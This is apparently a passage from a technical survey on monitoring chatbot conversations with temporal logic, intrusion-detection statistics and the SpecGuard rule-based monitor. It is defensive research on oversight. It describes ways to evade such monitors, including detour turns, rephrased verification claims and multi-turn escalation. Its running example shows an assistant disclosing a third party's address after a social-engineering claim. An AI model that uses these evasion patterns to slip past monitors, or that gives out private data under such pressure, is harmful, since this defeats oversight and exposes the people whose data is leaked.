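Some patterns are easier to describe going forward. Suppose the phone company wants to catch conversations in which a caller claims an earlier verification and the assistant discloses account details on the very next turn. The pattern has the general form "eventually p, and q on the next turn":

$$\varphi=\mathbf{F}\,(c\land\mathbf{X}\,d).$$

Here the formula describes the forbidden behaviour, so the monitor should raise an alarm when φ becomes true.

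One way to compile it is formula progression. After each turn, the monitor replaces the formula with whatever still has to happen. "Eventually" means now or later, so φ is equivalent to (c ∧ X d) ∨ X φ. If the caller makes no claim on this turn, the first half is false and φ remains. If the caller does make the claim, d ∨ φ remains. A disclosure on the next turn then makes the formula true, which completes the pattern. Without a disclosure, the search continues with d ∨ φ if the caller has just repeated the claim, and with φ otherwise.

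No other formulas ever arise, so the monitor needs three states.

| Current state | Claim only | Disclosure only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching (φ) | Claim made | Searching | Claim made | Searching |
| Claim made (d ∨ φ) | Claim made | Alarm | Alarm | Searching |
| Alarm (true) | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

In the six-turn example, the monitor stays in "searching" through turn 4, moves to "claim made" in turn 5 and reaches "alarm" in turn 6. Amjad and colleagues proved that formula progression gives correct verdicts, and finds every verdict the turns so far allow, if the program that simplifies the formulas is powerful enough. A computer has checked their proofs.

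This rule is easy to evade. If the caller makes the claim, talks about the weather for one turn and then asks for the address, the monitor will have returned to "searching" before the request. Replacing "next" with "eventually" catches this case but also flags callers who make the claim, then pass a proper check and get their own address. A better pattern is F(c ∧ (¬v U (d ∧ ¬v))), which matches a claim followed at any distance by a disclosure, with no verification from the claim through the disclosure. The compiler handles all three versions equally well, so the rule's author has to choose among them.

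Bauer and colleagues give a general method for building a monitor from an LTL rule. They build one automaton that accepts the infinite traces obeying the rule and another that accepts those breaking it. For every state of each automaton, they compute whether the automaton can still accept any continuation. If the first automaton can accept no continuation of the turns so far, the conversation has permanently broken the rule. If the second can accept none, the conversation has permanently satisfied it. The method then makes both automata deterministic, runs them side by side and merges equivalent states, which produces the smallest possible deterministic monitor. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) still follows this procedure.

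Their worked example comes from C++, where starting a thread before the program finishes initialising can cause errors. The rule is ¬spawn U init, and its monitor has three states: undecided, violated if a thread starts too early, and satisfied once initialisation finishes. Replacing "spawn" with "disclosed" and "init" with "verified" gives a monitor for the phone company.

### Satisfied, violated or undecided

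The three verdicts have exact definitions. For the turns u seen so far and a rule φ,

$$[u\models\varphi]=\begin{cases}\text{satisfied} & \text{if every infinite continuation of } u \text{ obeys } \varphi,\\ \text{violated} & \text{if no infinite continuation of } u \text{ obeys } \varphi,\\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The monitor gives a verdict of satisfied or violated at the earliest turn that settles the matter. That verdict is final, so the monitor can stop checking the rule. Bauer and colleagues argue that having only two verdicts would be misleading, because "no violation yet" differs from "no violation possible any more". For example, ¬d U v can fail at any moment before a successful identity check, but not after it.

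Which verdicts a monitor can ever reach depends on the rule.

| Rule | Formula | Possible final verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant never discloses account details | G ¬d | violated |
| The assistant verifies the caller at some point | F v | satisfied |
| The assistant discloses nothing until it verifies the caller | ¬d U v | satisfied or violated |
| After every mention of self-harm, the assistant eventually gives a helpline number | G(m → F h) | none |

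In the last row, *m* stands for the mention of self-harm and *h* for the helpline number. The verdict stays undecided forever, because the assistant could always give the number on the next turn, and the user could always mention self-harm again and get no number.

Rules like this are common. Bauer and colleagues tried their tool on 97 usable LTL formulas from a collection of specifications that engineers had written for real systems, and 43 of the formulas could never produce a verdict. The other 54 were monitorable, meaning that a final verdict always remained possible.

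The helpline rule needs a deadline to be useful. The formula G(m → (h ∨ X h)) requires the number in the same reply or the next one, and if neither includes it, the monitor reports a violation immediately after the second. The phone company could instead treat the conversation as finished after an hour of silence and apply LTLf to the complete log, which would give auditors a verdict but too late to help the user.

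A rule is a safety property if every violation can be detected after finitely many turns. The term comes from program verification and is unrelated to AI safety, so "the assistant always ends with a question mark" is also a safety property. A rule is a co-safety property if its satisfaction can always be detected after finitely many turns. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, as are some rules in neither class.

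### What a monitor can prevent

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps of a running program and can stop the program before a forbidden step. Such a monitor must judge each execution on its own. It can't allow a bad beginning because later steps might repair it, and it must reject every bad execution after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that any policy enforceable in this way is a safety property.

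He described the monitors as security automata. His example for "no messages after reading a file" has two states. The program may do anything in the "no file read" state, and reading a file moves the automaton to "file read". That state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send one. The one-bit monitor for the phone company works the same way, with no transition for a disclosure while the bit is 0. Several monitors can run together and enforce all their rules at once, so a developer can add rules one at a time.

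Some privacy policies fall outside this class because they concern sets of conversations rather than individual ones. Suppose the assistant answers "I can't discuss that account" when a person is a customer and "I can't find that account" when they are not. Neither reply breaks a rule by itself, but anyone who compares them learns who the customers are. Schneider notes that a monitor can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter policy, for example one that requires the same refusal in both cases.

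A monitor can't enforce every safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. The paper shows that a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins. It can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because the passing of time breaks the rule, and stopping the program after the deadline is too late.

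A chatbot monitor can block the chatbot's replies but can't control what users write. It can therefore enforce "no disclosure within three turns of a failed identity check", but it can only detect a breach of "callers must not lie about being verified". It can also enforce a deadline counted in turns. For example, if the helpline number must appear in the next reply, the monitor can block any next reply that lacks it. Blocking a reply doesn't help if the number must appear within ten seconds. Basin and colleagues mention stronger mechanisms that insert or suppress actions. A monitor that could add the number itself would come closer to what the rule's author wants than one that only blocks.

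To block a reply, the monitor has to evaluate the propositions on a draft, so its designer has to decide what it records after a block. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) discusses this problem for AI agents that use tools. If a monitor enters a permanent "violated" state when it blocks a forbidden attempt, it will then block everything, including later valid requests. A recoverable monitor checks whether the pending action is permitted given the actions completed so far. For the phone company, it would block the draft with the address in turn 6 but release the address in turn 7 if the account holder had passed the check by then. The blocked draft still belongs in the audit log, because it is evidence that the assistant gave in.

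Ferrando also proves that such a gate prevents every unsafe action under four conditions: every action passes through the gate, the gate has an accurate record of what was completed, it rejects every unsafe candidate, and a rejection or monitor failure stops the action. A system that still sends replies when the monitor times out doesn't meet the last condition.

### What each turn costs

For a past-time formula, Havelund and Roşu's monitor takes time proportional to n·m, where n is the length of the trace and m the size of the formula. The time per turn therefore stays about the same as the conversation grows. The monitor stores two bits for each part of the formula. G(d → O v) has four parts to evaluate at every turn (the implication, d, O v and v), so the generated program uses eight bits, although one would be enough. A hundred rules with twenty parts each would take 4,000 bits, or 500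 bytes, for a conversation of any length.

Future-time formulas can require larger monitors. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, and Bauer and colleagues note that no construction of a single deterministic monitor can avoid this for all of LTL. But for the 54 monitorable formulas in their collection, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. A developer also has to construct the monitor only once, before deployment.

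The exact verdict on a formula is hard to compute partly because it doesn't follow from the verdicts on the formula's parts. Before the first turn, "eventually v" and "eventually not v" are both undecided, yet "eventually v or eventually not v" is certain to be true. Computing the exact verdict is PSPACE-complete, so it is very probably intractable for the worst formulas. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) describes a polynomial-time method that does combine the verdicts on the parts. It can't detect that a formula is always true or always false, so it sometimes returns "undecided" when the answer is already certain. A person writing rules for a chatbot is unlikely to include many such formulas on purpose.

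Monitoring takes little computation because the rules are written in temporal logic, not because they are safety properties. Roşu proved that there are as many safety properties as real numbers, that no notation can express all of them, and that monitoring one can be arbitrarily hard. Temporal logic cannot express most of these properties, but its rules always compile to a finite machine, which in practice is usually small. In a chatbot, running this machine takes negligible computation compared with extracting the propositions from the text.

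### Rules that need numbers

Ordinary temporal logic can count up to a fixed limit. "At least three refusals" is F(r ∧ X F(r ∧ X F r)), and its monitor needs four states. The logic can also express fixed combinations. If an assistant must never reveal a person's city, employer and work schedule in the same conversation, three "once" bits are enough, one for each fact. For a rule against revealing any three of ten such facts, the formula would have to list 120 combinations, but a monitor needs only ten bits.

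A monitor with a fixed number of states can't check rates. Suppose an alarm should go off when more than half of the assistant's replies so far flatter the user. A monitor with k states can't distinguish all the numbers from 0 to k, so there must be two numbers, i < j, for which a conversation with i flattering replies and one with j leave it in the same state. If both conversations continue with i replies without flattery, flattery makes up exactly half of the first and more than half of the second. The monitor is still in the same state for both, so it must be wrong about one of them. Sums of risk scores cause the same problem when the total can grow without limit.

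*Program Monitoring with LTL in EAGLE*, by Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, presents a rule-based framework that extends the logic to real time, as in "within 24 hours", and to forms of quantification, as in "for every account". With quantification, a more natural rule could replace the one about switching accounts, namely that every disclosure about an account needs a verification for that same account. The memory needed to check this rule grows with the number of accounts mentioned, but not with the number of turns. For access control, Schneider had already described a security automaton of this kind, whose state lists who may do what to which object.

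*Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (Felli, Montali and colleagues, 2022) adds linear arithmetic to LTLf. This lets rules compare numbers from different moments, so a rule could express "the risk score rises on three turns in a row". To give a verdict, the monitor has to consider every possible finite continuation, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula with arithmetic can ever be true.

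A developer can also do the arithmetic outside the logic and pass in only the result, as a proposition such as "the total risk score is above 5". Checking the temporal part then takes no more computation than before. But the rule is only as meaningful as the score, and someone has to justify the threshold of 5.

### The propositions have to be true

All these guarantees concern the trace. If the trace is wrong, the monitor computes the correct verdict for a conversation that didn't take place.

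Ferrando states what a trace must preserve. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives from the real sequence of events τ, and b(τ) the correct answer to the question that the rule poses. An exact monitor exists only if

$$\text{obs}(\tau)=\text{obs}(\tau')\ \Longrightarrow\ b(\tau)=b(\tau')$$

for all sequences that can occur. Suppose the phone company's trace records only that somebody said the caller was verified. A caller whom a colleague really checked and a caller who is lying then produce the same trace, but the assistant should give the address only to the first. No rule, however clever, can separate them. Ferrando notes that a language model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. The proposition *v* should therefore come from the system that performs identity checks, not from anything that the caller or the assistant says.

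As in a booking tracker, a single error can carry over into later turns. In turn 5, the assistant thanks the caller for saying that a colleague has verified them. If the grounding step wrongly records this as a verification, the bit changes to 1 and the monitor permits every later disclosure. If the step misses a real verification, every later disclosure to that caller raises a false alarm.

The machine is deterministic, so rewording a conversation can change the verdict only by changing the propositions in the trace. The effect of rewording therefore depends on which propositions the rule uses. If the caller says that they went through all of this with the last person and the grounding step misses the claim, the pattern F(c ∧ X d) stays in "searching" and the monitor raises no alarm when the assistant gives out the address. The rule G(d → O v) doesn't use the caller's claim, so it still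 catches the disclosure. It does depend on recognising an address in the assistant's reply, but the caller can influence that reply only indirectly, for instance by asking the assistant to spell the address backwards.

Storing the trace lets someone audit the verdict. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, includes a monitor's verdict among the results that an independent tool could check. In the phone company example, that tool would rerun the rule on the stored propositions and confirm that turn 6 broke it. Someone would still have to read the conversation to check whether the propositions were right.

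## Intrusion detection over whole sessions: memory, evidence and false alarms

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer or network for signs of an attack. Runtime verification checks a trace against written rules and gives a definite verdict if the trace is correct, but intrusion detection often relies on weak evidence, because one suspicious event rarely settles whether an attack is under way. Security researchers have therefore studied how to combine evidence over a whole session and how many false alarms to expect.

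### From single packets to sessions

In a port scan, an attacker tries many addresses on a network to find vulnerable servers. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a sweep through all of a site's addresses from an acceptable connection to its main web server. Each attempt in the sweep can look like an ordinary connection, so a detector has to remember which addresses the same source has already tried.

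A detector may need memory even to read a single command, because networks divide long messages into packets. *STATL* (Eckmann, Vigna and Kemmerer, 2002) describes detectors including NetSTAT, which reassembles the packets and keeps track of open connections before it looks for attacks.

Early scan detectors counted the addresses each source contacted. The Network Security Monitor, for example, flagged any source that contacted more than 15 within a set time. This method misses slow scans and can wrongly flag a search engine's crawler, which also contacts many machines. Later designs store more than a count, and they differ in what they compare the record with.

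### Profiles of normal behaviour

Anomaly detection flags behaviour that is unusual for a particular user, program or computer. Dorothy Denning published an early model of it in 1987. Axelsson explains in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the first such systems learned what was normal for each user. They were meant to catch new attacks, and employees misusing legitimate access, without anyone describing the behaviour in advance. But people change their habits, and a system that updates its profiles to match can also learn to treat an intruder's behaviour as normal.

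Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of people. A program uses system calls to ask the operating system for things like opening a file. The researchers recorded which calls normally follow which others within a short distance. Their small example starts from this normal run:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

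For distances up to three, the table lists `read` and `getrlimit` one place after `open`, `mmap` two places after it, and `mmap` and `close` three places after it. The other calls have similar entries. If a new run has `open` instead of `mmap` in fourth place, four of its pairs are missing from the table. A run of L calls with a maximum distance of k contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. With L = 8 and k = 3, that is 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22 percent.

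The main experiment used sendmail, a program that delivers email. Processing 112 test messages took over 1.5 million system calls, but a table of about 1,500 entries described them all. The detector needs only this table and the last few calls, so its memory use doesn't grow as the program runs.

With a window of six calls, successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program produced mismatch rates of 0.3 to 4.2 percent. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, produced 1.8 percent, more than some of the attacks. The mismatch rate measures how unusual a run is, which is only loosely related to how harmful it is. Forrest and colleagues also expected the method to miss intruders who log in with someone else's password, because the programs then behave normally.

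Forrest and colleagues attribute the stable patterns to program code being static and making its system calls at fixed places. Conversations have no similar constraint. A user who moves from recipes to divorce law is doing something new and harmless, while the six-turn phone company conversation could look quite normal. Profiling the assistant may work better than profiling the user. Forrest and colleagues chose programs with administrator rights partly because those programs have a limited range of behaviour. This is also true of a phone company's assistant, though much less so of a general-purpose chatbot.

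### Attacks as changes of state

A developer can describe the attack instead of normal behaviour. Porras (1993) proposed representing an attack as a series of changes that take a computer from an initial state to a compromised one. Ilgun, Kemmerer and Porras (1995), in *State transition analysis*, used this idea in a detector for Unix, with diagrams that include only the events an attack needs to succeed. Comparable tools matched the log against the exact records that a known attack was expected to leave. An attacker who used different commands to produce the same effect on the computer left different records, and the new rules described that effect.

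The phone company could draw such a diagram, with the states "start", "refused" and "compromised", for breaches of its rule that a refusal stands until the assistant verifies the caller. The diagram resembles the automata of runtime verification, but Eckmann and colleagues' language STATL adds ways to follow several attacks at once. Each possible attack in progress has its own instance of the diagram, which can store details such as the account number. Some steps move an instance to the next state, while others leave it in place and start a copy in the next state, because one early step can lead to several attacks. An "unwinding" step returns an instance to an earlier state when something undoes its progress, as a successful identity check would here. Timers can remove instances that can no longer become complete attacks, which frees memory.

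This work also includes a solution to a problem much like rephrasing. The Unix detector USTAT receives 125 types of log record, ignores 90 of them and translates the other 35 into 20 types of event. Similar actions that produce different records become the same event, so the rules can catch unseen variations of an attack. The translation is manageable because the operating system has a fixed list of record types, but there is no such list of the sentences a caller could use to claim that a colleague has verified them.

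State-transition rules still cover only modeled attacks and their close variants. A caller who opens with a convincing story, and so never gets a refusal, would not trigger the diagram above.

### Specifications of intended behaviour

Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt wrote specifications of what 15 Unix programs with administrator rights were supposed to do, rather than descriptions of typical behaviour or attacks. Their system searched the logs for operations that violated these specifications. UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* explains that they chose this approach because detecting known attacks requires knowing the vulnerabilities, which are often subtle and hard to find. A specification can catch an attack through an unknown vulnerability, provided the attack makes the program do something it shouldn't.

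The phone company's rule that every disclosure needs an earlier identity check is a specification of this kind. The three approaches would treat its six-turn conversation differently:

| Approach | What the developer supplies | Likely result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Records of ordinary calls | Possibly no alarm, since each step is common |
| State transitions | A diagram of the attack | Alarm, if the diagram covers this kind of pressure |
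| Specification | A rule about disclosures | Alarm at turn 6, whatever story the caller told |

The specification works best here because the company knows exactly when its assistant may disclose an address. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can write equally precise rules for some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. But a program can't check a rule like "give no dangerous advice" without first determining which advice is dangerous.

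### Adding up weak evidence

When no single event is decisive, a monitor can measure how strongly each one favours an attack. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out when to stop collecting such evidence, and Jung and colleagues applied the method to port scans. It compares two hypotheses, H₀ (harmless) and H₁ (harmful). After observations x₁ to xₙ, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid H_1)}{P(x_i\mid H_0)}.$$

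The test decides "harmful" when Λₙ reaches an upper threshold and "harmless" when it falls to a lower one. Otherwise it waits for the next observation. If the designer wants a false positive rate of at most α and a recall of at least β, the thresholds are

$$\eta_1=\frac{\beta}{\alpha},\qquad \eta_0=\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

The upper threshold, η₁, can't exceed the ratio of the recall to the false positive rate, because every sequence of observations that ends in the decision "harmful" is at least η₁ times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Adding up the probabilities of these sequences gives the recall under H₁ and the false positive rate under H₀. The formula uses the desired rates in place of the actual ones, so it is slightly inexact. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.99, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99, and the actual false positive rate is at most 0.0101.

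Suppose the phone company's assistant refuses 30 percent of requests from callers who are after someone else's data and 10 percent of requests from everyone else. Each refusal is then three times likelier under the harmful hypothesis. A caller makes five requests and the assistant refuses them all. To get the probability that the caller is after someone else's data, the monitor multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. If one caller in a hundred is after such data, the prior odds are 1/99, and after five refusals

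$$\frac{1}{99}\times 3^5=\frac{243}{99}\approx 2.45,\qquad \frac{2.45}{1+2.45}\approx 0.71.$$

| Refusals | Likelihood ratio | Probability if 1 caller in 100 is harmful | Probability if 1 in 10,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 9 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 27 | 21% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 81 | 45% | 0.80% |
| 5 | 243 | 71% | 2.4% |

Wald's test would raise the alarm at the fifth refusal, when the ratio passes 99. This holds for either prior, since the thresholds don't depend on how common harmful callers are. The monitor stores only the ratio and multiplies it once per turn.

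For port scans, the observation is whether a connection to a new address succeeds. Scanners don't know which addresses are in use, so many of their attempts fail. Jung and colleagues assumed that 80 percent of a harmless source's connections succeed, compared with 20 percent of a scanner's. Each failure then multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each success divides it by 4. Four failures in a row give a ratio of 256, which is enough for an alarm. By the formula, the test needs an average of 5.4 attempts to catch a scanner. If 40 percent of the scanner's attempts succeeded, the average would rise to 11.8, because the two kinds of source would be harder to tell apart.

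The researchers tested this on a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and compared it with two existing detectors, Bro and Snort. As configured, Bro flagged sources that contacted 20 different addresses, counting only failed attempts for common services. Snort flagged sources that contacted five different addresses within 60 seconds.

| | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
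| Known scanners flagged, of 121 | 121 | 121 | 63 |
| Suspected scanners flagged, of 692 | 659 | 0 | 28 |
| Presumed harmless sources flagged, of 2,811 | 30 | 0 | 57 |
| Average addresses contacted before detection | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

The speed is impressive, but the accuracy figures need caution. The known scanners were the ones Bro had already found, so Bro was bound to score perfectly on them. The suspected scanners were sources with mostly failed connections, which is also the pattern the sequential test detects. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is nearly circular, but found the suspects resembled known malicious sources in other ways.

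### When turns depend on each other

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the observations are independent given the hypothesis. Conversations often violate this assumption. An honest caller who has forgotten their PIN will probably ask again after a refusal, and the assistant will refuse again for the same reason. Five such refusals are much weaker evidence than five independent ones.

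Suppose that after one refusal, the assistant refuses the next request 90 percent of the time for harmful callers and 60 percent of the time for ordinary ones. The first refusal still has a ratio of 3, but each later one has a ratio of only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The combined ratio is 3 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 15, and with a prior of 1 percent, the probability that the caller is harmful after five refusals is 13 percent instead of 71. If the later refusals only repeated the first, the probability would stay at 2.9 percent. A monitor that assumes independence would raise an alarm in all these cases.

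The correct calculation uses the probability of each turn given all the turns before it, which is much harder to estimate. Jung and colleagues note that some kinds of dependence can also keep the test from ever reaching a decision. If successful and failed connections alternate exactly, the ratio goes up and down forever. They thought runs of similar outcomes, which shorten the time to a decision, were more likely in practice. In a conversation, a quick decision based on repeated evidence may be wrong.

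The test also assumes that the same hypothesis holds throughout. Jung and colleagues' program ignored a source's later connections once it had classified the source as harmless. With the refusal rates from the example, each request that the assistant grants multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.9, so after 19 such requests the test would classify the caller as harmless and monitoring would end. Continuing to monitor only partly solves this, because the earlier requests still count in the caller's favor. From a ratio of 1/99, reaching the upper threshold takes nine refusals instead of five. A belief update that allows the hidden state to change, like the one in dialogue state tracking, limits how much those earlier requests count.

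The likelihoods can change too. In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot point out that machines and services now come and go on many networks, so a failed connection may mean only that a machine is temporarily off. A new version of a chatbot's model that refuses more or fewer requests would also change the likelihoods, and the developer would have to estimate the ratios again.

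### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with good recall and a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful sessions are rare. Axelsson calculated this for a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. If the detector finds every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and 2 percent of its alarms are real.

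Axelsson assumed these inputs, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on their exact values. Recall matters much less than the false positive rate. In the better case, reducing recall from 100 to 70 percent lowers the share of alarms that are real only from 66 to 58 percent.

Now suppose that one chatbot conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor has a recall of 98 percent and a false positive rate of 3 percent. Among a million conversations, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 98 of them. It also raises an alarm on 3 percent of the other 999,900, which is 29,997. There are about 300 false alarms for each true one:

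$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.98\times0.0001}{0.98\times0.0001+0.03\times0.9999}\approx0.0033.$$

Perfect recall would barely help, since it would add only two true alarms. To get one false alarm per true one, the developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.01 percent, roughly 300 times lower. Checking each alarm with a second monitor that has the same error rates could reduce the ratio to about nine to one, but only if the two monitors' mistakes were independent. The ratio would fall much less if both misread the same sentences in the same way.

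For a monitor that gives a verdict at every turn, it also matters whether the false positive rate is measured per turn or per conversation. If the rate is 0.1 percent per turn and errors are independent, about 4.9 percent of harmless fifty-turn conversations will raise at least one alarm.

Too many false alarms can make people stop paying attention to the true ones. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm system well before half its alarms are false. There can also be too many true alarms. The sequential test flagged nearly 14,000 sources in one day at the Berkeley laboratory, but the laboratory's blocking system couldn't handle thousands of blocks a day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies with waiting times, because responding to every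 alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

### Conversations have no protocol

The mathematics of evidence and base rates applies to chat unchanged, since it doesn't depend on what the observations are. Some practical lessons also carry over. Jung and colleagues got good results from one simple fact about how the target responded, which suggests that a chat monitor should look at the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. They also had to decide whose behaviour to add up, because several people can share one network address and one person can use several. A chatbot provider has the same problem with shared accounts and with users who continue a project in a new conversation.

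Some harmless sessions will always resemble attacks. Of the sequential test's 33 false positives in its full evaluation at Berkeley, 29 were web crawlers and proxies (machines that pass on other people's traffic). Crawlers do scan the site, and Jung and colleagues consider it a policy decision whether to allow this. Whether to allow a safety researcher to test a chatbot with harmful requests is a similar question, which better statistics can't answer.

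Attackers learned to make harmful sessions resemble normal ones. In some cases, a monitor and the system it protected interpreted the same input differently, even though network protocols have precise grammars that define valid commands.

Conversations lack the formal grammar of a network protocol. An intrusion detector can read from the traffic whether a connection succeeded, but a chat monitor has to infer from free text whether the assistant refused. If it gets this wrong for a random 10 percent of turns, it records a refusal in 34 percent of harmful callers' turns (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) and 18 percent of ordinary callers' turns (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). The likelihood ratio for each recorded refusal falls from 3 to 1.9, so five recorded refusals raise a 1 percent prior probability that a caller is harmful to 20 percent, instead of 71 percent.

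Random errors affect both groups of callers equally, so the monitor can allow for them and collect more turns. Errors that depend on the user's wording are harder to correct for. If harmful callers find ways to claim verification that the monitor doesn't detect, it will record the claim less often for them than for honest callers who say it plainly. The ratio for a recorded claim can then fall below 1, which makes the claim evidence that the caller is honest.

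## Conversation monitors built from temporal logic

An intrusion detector can read many events directly from network traffic, but a conversation monitor has to construct its events from text. SpecGuard, Li and colleagues' system with 15 propositions, constructs them using hand-written text patterns and then checks the resulting trace against ten temporal logic rules. SpecGuard contains no trained model and needs no access to the chatbot's internals, so a developer can run it alongside any chatbot.

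### From text to propositions

SpecGuard first splits each message into short segments and applies either its English or its Chinese patterns. It has 52 text matchers, which search up to three neighbouring segments at a time. Each matcher is a fixed test for one feature, such as a numbered list of instructions, a number followed by a unit of measurement, a request for a method or a refusal phrase. For every match, the program records who wrote the text, what the matcher found and where. In long user messages, it skips quoted background material and focuses on the request.

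Six relation matchers then use these records, without rereading the text, to determine, among other things, what a request refers to. A request to "continue" doesn't specify what to continue, so SpecGuard searches the earlier conversation for a harmful objective that is still active and belongs to the same risk category, such as violence or privacy. If it finds none, it doesn't link the request to a harmful objective.

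Fixed conditions then determine which facts hold. For a reply to count as detailed assistance, for instance, the user must have asked for something practical, and the same passage must contain the dangerous subject, a procedure and specific parameters or code. The reply must also not be an effective refusal. An isolated keyword is therefore not enough. The resulting facts set the 15 propositions:

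| Subject | Propositions |
|---|---|
| History (2) | The conversation has an active harmful context; an earlier turn established the objective |
| User's message (6) | States a harmful objective; asks for practical steps; uses an evasion tactic; asks to continue; becomes more specific or determined; refers to an earlier objective |
| Assistant's reply (7) | Has substantive content; gives procedural detail; names a specific method; enables action; gives harmful content tailored to a target; helps partially; refuses effectively |

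Li and colleagues deliberately left out propositions that state the verdict, such as "the reply is unsafe", and the program deletes eleven such labels if they appear in the evidence. But much of the judgement is still made in defining the remaining propositions, before the logic combines them. Someone has to decide what makes an objective harmful before a matcher can look for one, and the definition of procedural detail also refers to harm.

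### The ten rules

All ten rules describe forbidden patterns, and all of them require a reply that helps the user. Most use a shorthand, Q, for a reply with usable detail:

$$Q=\text{substantive}\land(\text{procedure}\lor\text{method}\lor\text{enablement}\lor\text{targeted})\land\lnot\text{refusal}.$$

Four rules apply within a single turn:

| Rule | User or context | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States a harmful objective and asks for practical steps | Substantive, with procedural detail and no refusal |
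| 2 | Active harmful context | Substantive, with a specific method and no refusal |
| 3 | States a harmful objective and asks for practical steps | Substantive, enables action or is targeted, with no refusal |
| 4 | States a harmful objective and uses an evasion tactic | Q |

The other six apply to two adjacent turns, and the reply in the second turn must always satisfy Q:

| Rule | First turn | Second turn |
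|---|---|---|
| 5 | The user states a harmful objective | The user asks to continue |
| 6 | The user states a harmful objective | The user becomes more specific or determined |
| 7 | The assistant refuses | The user asks to continue or refers to the earlier objective |
| 8 | The assistant helps partially | The user asks to continue, or becomes more specific or determined |
| 9 | An earlier turn has established the objective | The user asks to continue or refers to the earlier objective |
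| 10 | Active harmful context, and the reply satisfies Q | Active harmful context again |

SpecGuard never raises an alarm over a harmful question alone, so it doesn't flag users who ask about a dangerous subject and get a refusal or general safety information. It also can't flag an attack until the assistant has drafted a helpful reply.

Each single-turn rule compiles to an automaton with two states, "searching" and "alarm". The automaton for each cross-turn rule has a third state, "pending", which means that the last turn satisfied the first half of the rule. This is the same kind of automaton as the three-state monitor for a claim followed by a disclosure.

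During a live conversation, SpecGuard buffers the assistant's draft and runs copies of the automata on it. If none of them reaches "alarm", SpecGuard saves the new states and releases the reply. Otherwise it withholds the draft and passes the alarm to the operator's policy, which may block the reply, replace it or send it to a person for review. The saved trace stays as it was before the turn, so a user can try again without the failed attempt counting under the cross-turn rules, unless the operator's policy records it.

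### A refusal and a one-turn detour

Rule 7 seems made for the phone company conversation, in which the assistant refuses in turn 4 and gives out the partner's address in turn 6. In temporal logic, it is

$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{refusal}\land\mathbf{X}((\text{continue}\lor\text{refer back})\land Q)\big).$$

Suppose the grounding step identifies the caller's request for someone else's account data as a harmful objective. The table shows an invented trace of the last four turns, with only the propositions used in rules 7 and 9.

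| Turn | True propositions | Rule 7 | Rule 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | Searching | Searching |
| 4 | Established objective, effective refusal | Pending | Pending |
| 5 | Established objective | Searching | Pending |
| 6 | Established objective, request to continue, substantive content, targeted content | Searching | Alarm |

After the refusal in turn 4, rule 7 checks only the next turn. In turn 5, the caller says that a colleague has verified them, and the assistant only thanks them. This reply contains no usable detail, so the automaton returns to "searching". Rule 7 doesn't apply when the assistant discloses the address in turn 6, because the preceding reply was not a refusal. The rule would have raised an alarm if the caller had asked to continue in turn 5 and the assistant had disclosed the address then.

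Rule 9 catches the disclosure because its first condition remains true. The caller established the objective in turn 3, and the grounding step still marks it as established in turn 5. In turn 6, the caller asks to continue and the reply satisfies Q.

### The record behind an alarm

For every alarm, SpecGuard stores the evidence in a form that another program can check. Li and colleagues call this record a witness. In the example it would contain the following:

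| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | Rule 9, an established objective resumed with assistance |
| Turn 5 | "Established objective", with a reference to the caller's request in turn 3 |
| Turn 6, caller | "Request to continue", with the words that set it |
| Turn 6, assistant | "Substantive content" and "targeted content", with the passage containing the address |
| Fingerprints | One code computed from the rule and one from the trace, which change if anyone alters either |

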